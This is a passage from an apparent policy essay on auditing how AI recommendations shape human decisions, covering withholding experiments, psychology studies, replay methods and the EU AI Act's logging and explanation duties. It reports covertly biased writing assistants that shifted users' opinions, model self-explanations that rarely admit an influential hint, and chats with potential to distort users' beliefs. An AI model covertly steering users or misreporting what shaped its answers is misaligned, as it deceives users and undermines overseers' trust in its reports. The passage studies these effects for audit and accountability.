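An AI's influence on rare decisions is even harder to find. If officials take a drastic step in 2% of cases without the AI and 3% with it, the auditor needs about 3,800 cases in each group to detect the difference. An office with 500 cases a year would take about 15 years to collect both groups, and would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

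About 2% of the children in Grimon and Mills's trial were removed into foster care, so the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but the sample contained only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in that comparison had 23. Failing to detect influence in so few cases is weak evidence that there was none. Agencies that use the same tool could pool their results if their staff use it in similar ways.

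### Random withholding as a routine audit

Dane County stopped randomising after two and a half years. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county was to begin printing the assessment on 3 January 2020 for all eligible defendants in custody. Once judges see every score, the logs gain no new cases decided without one for comparison, so they can't show whether judges came to rely on the scores more heavily in later years.

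An agency could instead hide a small share of recommendations indefinitely, such as one in 20. To detect the same rise from 45% to 60%, it would need about 1,800 cases in which the tool recommended detention, compared with 340 if it hid half of them. But it would hide the recommendation in only about 90 cases instead of 170. A large benefits office could collect 1,800 cases in a few months and repeat the measurement every year.

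The log would need a few things that ordinary logs leave out:

- **The hidden recommendation.** The tool has to run in every case and store its output even when nobody sees it. Otherwise the auditor can't compare cases in which it recommended the same thing.
- **The random assignment.** Software should make it, and officials should not be able to reopen a file to get a different result.
- **Any leaks.** In Colorado, the score became available for 80 children in the comparison group because their families had changed. An official might also ask a colleague to look up a hidden score.
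- **What officials did with the output.** *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of software for college advisers, recommends storing the algorithm's output together with advisers' descriptions of how they used it. It also suggests assigning advisers to students at random, to separate the adviser's effect from the tool's.

Hiding the software's recommendation in some cases would help a regulator find out whether officials use their own judgment. If officials refuse far fewer claims when a recommendation to refuse is hidden, the software is changing many of their decisions. The test would not show whether those decisions are correct. Officials who know that a missing recommendation means an audit may also take more care over those cases than usual.

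Burke's claimant would gain less, because the audit would give only a range for the probability that the recommendation changed a refusal like the claimant's. But if similar claims were rarely refused without the recommendation, that range could be high enough to matter in an appeal.

The method works best for software that produces one clear recommendation for every file. It would have been little use in Kingsland, where the city manager decided when to consult ChatGPT and what to ask. If the city had blocked some of his requests at random, he could have opened another chatbot, and the city would have had no record of what ChatGPT would have advised. Two officials used ChatGPT on a single list of the humanities grants over a few days. They could have hidden its answers for a random half of the grants, but only if they had wanted its influence measured.

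## Whether people and outside reviewers can tell afterwards what AI contributed

When an office has neither recorded first answers nor hidden recommendations, a reviewer will usually ask the official what difference the AI made. The court in the humanities-grants case relied heavily on such testimony. Burke, the benefits officer who refused a claim after the AI made him doubt a large deposit, might tell a tribunal that the recommendation played no part. He could be lying, but he could also believe it.

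### Sincere but mistaken explanations

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they chose something. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their choices tend to name whatever cause seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

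Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give a participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and some who missed a swap praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, Hall, Johansson and a colleague secretly reversed some of the answers on people's forms, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

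An official who reads the log before giving her account of a decision might defend reasons that a misleading entry attributes to her. A reviewer should therefore take her account before showing her the log.

Critics have disputed how far these findings go. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used a pattern across a whole group to judge what each person said about a single choice. Some shoppers would have picked the same pair wherever it lay, so they were right to deny that position mattered. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking about at the time, even if they are poor at explaining causes later. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but had an expert help some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. So a careful interview soon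 after a decision could be much more informative than a lawyer's question a year later.

### Remembering which ideas came from a chatbot

Before an official can say whether an AI's idea changed her decision, she has to remember that the idea came from the AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this kind of memory in 184 people. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the researchers showed them the 40 sentences, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered, participants said whether they had produced the idea and the wording alone or with the chatbot's help.

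The table gives the estimated share of correct answers. Guessing would be right half the time.

| How the participant had worked | Right about the idea | Right about the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot's idea, own sentence | 38% | 79% |
| Own idea, chatbot's sentence | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot's idea, chatbot's sentence | 79% | 89% |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually claimed the idea as theirs. An officer does much the same rewording when she reads an AI's comment on a file and then writes the decision letter herself. A reviewer who compared the letter with the AI's comment might find no copied wording, and the officer would probably misremember where the idea came from. A log of the AI's comment would be better evidence than the letter or her memory, but it could not rule out that she had noticed the same point before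 she opened the chat.

People also made the opposite mistake. When they came up with the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea about a third of the time. So an official who admits that "the AI suggested it" may also be wrong.

Participants rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 for the ideas they remembered correctly only 38% of the time, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They also said they had worked on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen.

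The participants were paid to produce 40 small ideas, and an official may remember one difficult case much better. But a benefits officer who handles dozens of similar claims a day and has to answer questions a year later could easily do worse. Zindulka and colleagues point out that courts may ask lawyers which parts of a document AI generated, sometimes months after they filed it.

### Opinions that shift without people noticing

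An AI can also change what someone thinks while helping them write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

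People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant said so, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument.

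Smith and Miller's objection applies here as well. The experiment shows that participants as a group underestimated the assistant's effect on what they wrote, but it doesn't show which of them were mistaken. If the favourable assistant never turned anyone against social media, it made supporters of about ten people in every hundred, so many of those who said it hadn't changed their minds could have been right.

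Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because people asked at the start might have stuck to their answers. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. But the opinions people remembered had also shifted towards the assistant's view, by 14% of a standard deviation, against about 20% for their current opinions. If a tribunal asks Burke what he thought before he saw the recommendation, his answer may already reflect some of the influence the tribunal is trying to measure.

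*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, describes two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that participants in one experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools, and that an assistant favouring the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

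In the other experiment, the researchers had asked people for their opinions weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on people's memories. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias made no difference, whether beforehand or afterwards. An official's statement that she knew the software could be biased is therefore weak evidence that it did not sway her.

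Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The shift in opinion also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Those people selected themselves into that group, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than the main result. But if the finding is right, an auditor who counts accepted suggestions would record zero for some people the assistant influenced, so the log would have to store every suggestion the software displayed.

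### How well outsiders can judge

An outside reviewer has less reason than the official herself to make her look independent, but also has less evidence. Without a log, the reviewer may not recognise the AI's work. Zindulka and colleagues cite several studies in which people were hardly better than chance at identifying AI-generated text.

Researchers could quite easily use a log to measure reviewers' accuracy. They could take an experiment in which people answered before and after seeing an AI's advice, delete the first answers from the records, and ask reviewers to identify who had switched. Checking the reviewers' responses against the deleted answers would show how often they were right. The closest studies, which are experiments on mock jurors and analyses of chat transcripts, did not score anyone against known switches, so they don't show how often a reviewer would be right.

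Plain accuracy would be a misleading score for such a test. In the imaginary office where the AI changed only 20 of the 970 decisions that followed its recommendation, an auditor who always answered "no influence" would be right 98% of the time but miss all 20 changed decisions. A better score is balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of influenced decisions the auditor detects and the percentage of uninfluenced decisions the auditor correctly identifies. The auditor who always says no would get 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

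### Mock jurors and blame

Experiments with mock jurors have asked how much they blame people who used AI, not whether they can tell what the AI contributed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The researchers kept the mistake the same in every version but told participants different things about the AI.

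| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A record showing that the AI had correctly found the bleed greatly weakened the radiologist's defence, even though the radiologist had rejected the finding. When the AI also missed the bleed, its result may have influenced the radiologist to miss it by giving false reassurance. Participants could side with either party without deciding whether this had happened.

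A follow-up experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, bears more directly on the value of a baseline judgement. In it, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI's warning, and in the other both before and after it. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice.

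So a doctor may have a legal reason to record an opinion before seeing the AI's. But participants may have given credit for the second look rather than for the independent first look. A third version, with two looks after the warning, would distinguish between these explanations. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

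The records may change the decisions they are supposed to document, pushing officials and doctors in opposite directions. The freelancers in Almog's experiment kept answers they doubted because they didn't want to look dependent on AI. A radiologist who knows about the mock jurors has a reason to accept a doubtful warning, because the log would make a mistaken rejection look worse.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to Germany. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor had been to accept or reject an AI's advice on a dose of chemotherapy. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were:

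| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Participants seem to have treated the AI as a second opinion that supported the doctor, which it could be even if it had not affected the doctor's choice. The researchers told participants that the treatment had harmed the patient and that causation was not in dispute, but did not ask them whether the doctor would have given the same dose without the AI. A judge who wants to know that should ask the jury separately, because a jury's view of who behaved well is poor evidence of what the AI changed.

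### Signs of influence in Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, holds far more transcripts than any court will see. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

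A transcript seldom shows a user's values or what the user did next, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could have these effects. A conversation in which Claude writes a complete message for a user to send to an estranged partner has potential. If the user later says they sent it and "it wasn't me", the researchers count the effect as actualised.

One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" potential. According to Anthropic, severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Signs of an actual effect appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and the researchers found none for value judgements.

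Anthropic's figures also allow a rough comparison of potential and actual distortion. About 0.5% of conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about a tenth as many contained signs that this had happened. About 0.9% had moderate or severe potential to distort actions, and about a fiftieth as many contained such signs. People may seldom act on Claude's scripts, or they may act just as often but not mention it, because beliefs tend to come up in the chat while people send messages to a partner through another app.

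Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual effects are probably too low, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not connect a script in one chat with an apology in the next. A court could make such connections if it had a person's whole chat history, like the one the Kingsland city manager released.

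Errors could also go in the other direction. The signs of an effect are mostly users' remarks about themselves, such as "you made me do stupid things", and a person who regrets a message may find it comforting to blame the chatbot. These remarks also don't establish what the user would have sent without Claude, which might have been worse.

The check on Claude's ratings was fairly lenient. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of every rating except "none". The human raters read the same transcripts as Claude and, like Claude, did not know what the users did afterwards.

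Users' ratings would mislead a reviewer. Anthropic found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them rated the chats favourably. An official's satisfaction with a conversation is therefore not evidence that the AI didn't influence her judgement.

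About 3% of conversations about law and government had moderate or severe potential, and fewer than 0.1% showed signs of an actual effect. These were consumer chats, so the figures are weak evidence about officials at work. They are also hard to check, because researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on the companies' published analyses or on public datasets that may not reflect ordinary use, although Anthropic has let three outside institutions run their own studies in a pilot.

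### Rerunning the AI without one input

A model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first time, so a reviewer can remove one piece of information and see whether the answer changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Did the Model Use That?* to test whether models correctly report what influenced them.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model a question with a hint, such as a user's suggested answer, and asked it to name any information it had relied on. They then asked the question four more times without the hint. They counted the hint as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with the hint but repeated it at most once in the four reruns. They counted the hint as non-influential if the model repeated the answer three or four times, or had not followed the hint in the first place. They excluded cases with two repeats.

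The models' explanations of their own behaviour were unreliable. For nine of the eleven leading models the researchers tested, the explanations acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini's explanations did so in 71%, but they also credited the user in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. None of the eleven models scored above 66% for balanced accuracy. The researchers then trained four smaller models on the results of the reruns, which raised their balanced accuracy to between 85% and 90%. Reviewers who want to know what shaped an AI's recommendation should rerun the model instead of relying on its explanation.

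Suppose an officer types, "I'm inclined to refuse this claim because of the deposit. Do you agree?" and the AI agrees. A reviewer can rerun the request several times without the officer's opinion. If the AI still recommends refusal nearly every time, its agreement did not depend on her opinion. If it usually recommends approval, it was probably repeating her view.

Four reruns are too few for a dispute about one claim. If the AI would recommend refusal half the time without the officer's opinion, there is a 31% chance that it will do so at most once in four reruns, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the officer's opinion almost entirely determined the recommendation. There is an equal chance of three or four refusals, which would suggest that the opinion had almost no effect. With a hundred reruns, the reviewer could estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points.

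Even an exact rate would not fully explain the particular answer in the log, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the AI recommends refusal in 90% of runs with the officer's opinion and 40% without it. Under Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that the logged recommendation depended on her opinion is between 56% and 67%. This range is much narrower than the one from a typical trial on people, and the reviewer can get it by rerunning a single case.

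Removing one input at a time can also miss influence when either of two inputs, such as the officer's opinion and a colleague's note, would have been enough to produce the same decision. The reviewer also has to remove both together. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with two hints, but the hints pointed to different answers, so this problem did not arise.

### What a replay needs

To rerun an AI as it was on the day, a reviewer needs:

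- the exact model version, which the provider must still be able to run
- the settings, such as the one that controls how random the output is
- the whole conversation, including any earlier chats the system remembered
- every file, search result or database entry the system retrieved, as it stood then
- any instructions that the user could not see

The opinionated writing assistant shows why the hidden instructions matter. Before each participant's text, Jakesch's team inserted a sentence telling the model to explain why social media is good or bad. They repeated the instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, because the model otherwise drifted towards the participant's own view. They removed both instructions before any text appeared on the screen. A reviewer who reran the model on only the visible text would have left out these instructions and might have concluded that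 the assistant was unbiased.

A deployer that buys an AI tool may not have these instructions, since the company that sells it often writes them. The deployer may also lose access to an old version of the tool when the provider retires it. An office that expects disputes could have the software produce a second recommendation in advance, without the officer's opinion as an input, and store it unseen. This is cheap for a single input but becomes expensive if the office wants to test every document in a thick file.

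### Why nobody can rerun Burke

Replay can show what the AI would have told Burke if the file had been different, but not what Burke would have done if the AI had told him nothing. He has already seen the recommendation and will remember it even if the tribunal gives him the file again without it.

The ledger proposed in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, which links the public's comments to changes in AI systems, has the same limit. Maintainers attach a test of the system's behaviour to each change, and others can run it before and after the change and on later versions. The test can show that the behaviour changed, but not whether the maintainers would have made the change without the comment.

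An office could keep a similar ledger of AI influence. On the day of the decision, Burke might write, "I was going to approve until the AI queried the deposit." A reviewer could replay the case to check whether the AI queries the deposit and whether its recommendation depends on it. If the AI never mentioned the deposit, Burke's explanation would be wrong. If it did, his explanation would be plausible, but the reviewer would still have to take his word that he was going to approve.

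Burke can't decide the claim again as if he had never seen the recommendation, but ten colleagues could decide it from the documents as they stood that day, without the recommendation or any hint of the result. If nine refused the claim, the agency could reasonably argue that a typical officer would have refused it without the AI. If only two did, the agency would have trouble explaining the refusal by the file alone. Either result would be about officers in general, and Burke, who thought the deposit was a gift, might have approved the claim even if nine of the ten refused it.

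## The EU AI Act: logging duties and the right to an explanation

The ten colleagues could decide Burke's claim afresh only if somebody had kept the documents as they stood when it was first decided. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require organisations to keep logs from many AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions. The duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it.

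The logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and asylum. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

### What the logs are for

Article 12 of the Act, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes:

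- identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

All three purposes concern how the software works, and none is to reconstruct how a person reached a decision with its help. For most systems the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so it doesn't expressly require a credit-scoring log to include the applicant's details, the score or what the lender did next.

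Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Six months can easily be too short, since the ordinary time limit for a civil claim in Germany, for example, is three years. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so a court might have a thorough description of the model but no record of what it produced for the person suing. Banks must keep these logs with the other documents that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them for longer.

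The retention duty covers only logs that the AI system generates automatically. If a loan officer records a refusal in the bank's ordinary loan software, the Act doesn't require the bank to keep that entry or to link it to the AI system's score.

### Who confirmed a face match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 12(3), the log must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14(5) prohibits the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

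A court can use the names to decide whom to question. But the log doesn't have to record what each person looked at or whether the second could see the first one's verdict. If the screen already showed "confirmed", the second confirmation is weak evidence. Both people also normally start from the match the system proposes, so neither provides a baseline judgement. Software could get closer to one by showing each of them the camera image beside several similar faces, as in a police line-up, without marking the system's choice.

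### Oversight and automation bias

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, addresses influence directly. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

A provider can use the system's interface and manual to show that it meets these requirements, and a deployer can show that it trained its staff. Neither shows whether an officer deferred to the software in a particular case. Awareness may not help much either, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on their opinions. Article 14 gives officers the power to override the system but doesn't set a minimum override rate, and staff at the Polish job centres had that power but hardly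 ever used it.

Article 14 allows for a better record. It requires providers to build in oversight measures where technically feasible, and one such measure could be a screen that prompts for a provisional decision before showing the score. The Act neither requires nor forbids such a screen.

### A refused loan

Suppose Anna Gruber asks a bank for a €10,000 loan in March 2028, after the logging duties for credit scoring have started. The bank's scoring system, which first went on sale that January, scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusal below 50. Gruber scores 46. A loan officer, Hahn, opens her file, sees the score and refuses the loan.

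Before using the system, the bank must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and describe how staff will oversee it. The bank must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and tell Gruber that it is using the system on her application. The table shows how far the log that Article 12 requires would answer a reviewer's five questions.

| Question | Does the required log answer it? | Other possible evidence |
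|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI? | Probably, though the Act doesn't say that an entry must identify Gruber | The bank's notice to her |
| What went in, and what came out? | Perhaps, if the provider decides that monitoring requires it | The loan file |
| Did Hahn see the output? | Not necessarily | Page views in the loan software |
| Does the decision match the output? | Not necessarily, because the log need not contain the decision | The score and the refusal letter |
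| Would the decision have differed without it? | No | A note Hahn made before he saw the score |

A sensible provider will log inputs and outputs anyway, because it is hard to find faults in a scoring system without them. The required log would then be enough to answer the first two questions.

If somebody linked the scores to the bank's decisions, an auditor could learn a good deal about the fifth. Applicants who score 49 are nearly identical on average to those who score 50, but the system recommends refusing only the first group. Suppose officers refuse 95% of applicants just below the line and 20% of those just above it. Under Tian and Pearl's formula, there is a 79% to 84% chance that someone refused just below the line would have got the loan with a score just above it. The bank could produce this evidence without hiding any scores.

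The method works only if nothing else changes at a score of 50, such as the documents officers ask for, and if nobody alters scores to move applicants across that cutoff. It also provides little evidence about an applicant who scored 15. Because it compares one recommendation with another, it can't show how the bank would have treated Gruber if it had never bought the system.

A regulator could obtain the data for this comparison, because providers must give a competent authority access to their logs on a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with that authority. The Act doesn't give Gruber a right to see the log herself, but she can complain to the authority under Article 85 or ask the bank for an explanation under Article 86.

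### What the bank has to explain

Article 86 applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain, clearly and usefully, the AI's role in reaching the decision and the main elements of the decision.

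*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describes the right to an explanation in Article 86 as the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected people. The European Parliament added the right late in the negotiations. Wendehorst and Dorffner think people mainly want the explanation to judge their chances of challenging the decision.

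The bank might tell Gruber that the system gave her a score of 46, and that a loan officer considered it with the rest of her application and refused the loan because of her existing debts. This describes the AI's role in the procedure, but it would be true whether Hahn had already decided to refuse, like Ames, or changed his mind on seeing the score, like Burke. Gruber would learn more if the bank added that the system recommends refusal below 50, how often officers lend to people who score below that, and whether Hahn had formed a view before he saw the score. The bank knows the threshold and could calculate how often officers lend below it, but it would have to rely on Hahn's memory for his first view unless it had chosen to record it.

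It is also unclear how much a decision must depend on the AI before Article 86 applies. Recital 171, in the Act's preamble, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the AI's output. If that is the test, Gruber may need to know how heavily Hahn relied on the score before she can establish her right to be told. The US National Archives' test for keeping chatbot records is circular in a similar way.

Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article more broadly, as covering in principle any use of the output that by its nature could substantially affect the result. This test is much easier to apply, because a reviewer can judge it from the design of the process. A score that appears before the decision with a recommendation attached would qualify, whether or not it changed Hahn's mind. The word "mainly" in the recital counts against this reading, but recitals help to interpret an article and cannot override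 it.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they don't materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because they only improve the result of work a person has already completed. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that Article 86 doesn't cover these exempted systems. But they argue that a deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid giving an explanation by claiming that it used the system only in a minor way, since it could then defeat the right whenever it liked. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, so Gruber's bank couldn't use it anyway.

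Tools used only after an officer has finished an assessment are the most likely to leave a clear record of the officer's views before and after using them. But as a side effect of the exemption, they are also among the most likely to fall outside the Act's logging duties.

### When the duties start

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason.

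| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general application, unchanged by the amendments |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, oversight and other high-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments delay Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the logging and oversight articles, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025), a talk given before the amendments, gave Article 86's starting date as 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date hasn't moved. On this reading, people gained the right to an explanation 16 months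 before deployers have to keep the logs that would help them provide it. Deployers' duty to tell people that they are using AI is also delayed, so many people wouldn't know to ask for an explanation.

The right to an explanation probably has little effect yet, because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems and the rule that puts Annex III systems in that class is in one of the delayed sections. A court could avoid this problem by reading Article 86 as referring directly to the list in Annex III.

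Article 111(2) is harder to get round. For high-risk systems on the market before the delayed duties begin in December 2027, the Act applies to the organisations that provide or use them "only if, as from that date", the systems undergo significant changes in design. Every credit-scoring system in use today falls into this group, and none can have changed after a date that is still in the future. Taken literally, Article 111(2) means that no bank has to answer a request under Article 86 before December 2027.

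Article 86 therefore probably applies formally but binds almost nobody until December 2027. The European Commission's public answers about the timetable give the same date for obligations concerning Annex III systems. Article 86 could still be read as binding earlier, because the amending regulation describes the grace period mainly as a way to give providers more time, and a bank doesn't need to redesign anything to explain a decision.

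The grace period will still matter after it ends. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, if at least one unit of a system was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model can benefit too, as long as the design doesn't change. If Gruber's bank had bought a model first sold in 2026 and not significantly altered since, the bank might have no logging duties under the Act in 2028 or later. Systems intended for public authorities have the 2030 deadline. If Burke's office were in the EU and used an older system, his claimant might have to wait until then for both the log and the explanation.

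### Unfinished logging standards

Standards could specify what the Act leaves vague, such as which events a credit-scoring log should contain. Two are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

National standards bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage and that the European document was at the earlier enquiry stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft in September. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets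 the requirements it covers.

The summary on StandICT.eu describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. A shared format would help a court compare logs from different providers. But the summary doesn't mention what people do with the output. Adding three fields would make these logs far more useful to someone investigating influence: when the output first appeared on the officer's screen, any provisional decision the officer had already entered, and a reference number linking the log entry to the final decision.

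### How far a decision rests on a score

European data-protection law already covers many of the same decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make them only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, and must usually let the person contest the result before a human reviewer.

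The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Regulators said in 2018 guidance that a token human isn't enough, because the person needs the authority and competence to depart from the computer's proposal. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that many people still thought Article 22 didn't apply if somebody could check the individual case. On that view, an officer who looked at each file but followed the computer out of automation bias could take the decision outside the rule.

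In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept secret how it weighted the factors and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this rule, the agency could refuse to explain because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could refuse because it didn't know how the score worked.

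The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This is an agreement rate for low-scoring applicants, so it doesn't show how many of them the banks would have refused without the score. The Court of Justice didn't need to know that, because its test is whether the bank relied on the score, not whether the score changed the decision. A claimant can meet such a test with evidence of a lender's usual practice, which is much easier to find than evidence of what one officer would have done without the score.

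A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, was about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

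This kind of explanation is a counterfactual about the model, which the provider can produce by replay. Gruber might learn that with €3,000 less debt she would have scored 52. She still wouldn't know whether Hahn would have lent to her at 52, or whether he would have refused her without seeing her score of 46. If the score automatically decides the application, a counterfactual about the score is also one about the decision. The more freedom an officer has to depart from the score, the less an explanation of the model reveals about the decision.

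The right to this information also applies only if there was an automated decision, so Gruber's bank could argue that Hahn relied little on the score. Consumer-credit rules that EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026 may help Gruber more. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a human review and an explanation that covers how the processing affected the decision. This right doesn't require proof that the lender relied mainly on the computer. It could also displace Article 86 of the AI Act in ordinary loan cases, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

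### Missing evidence in liability cases

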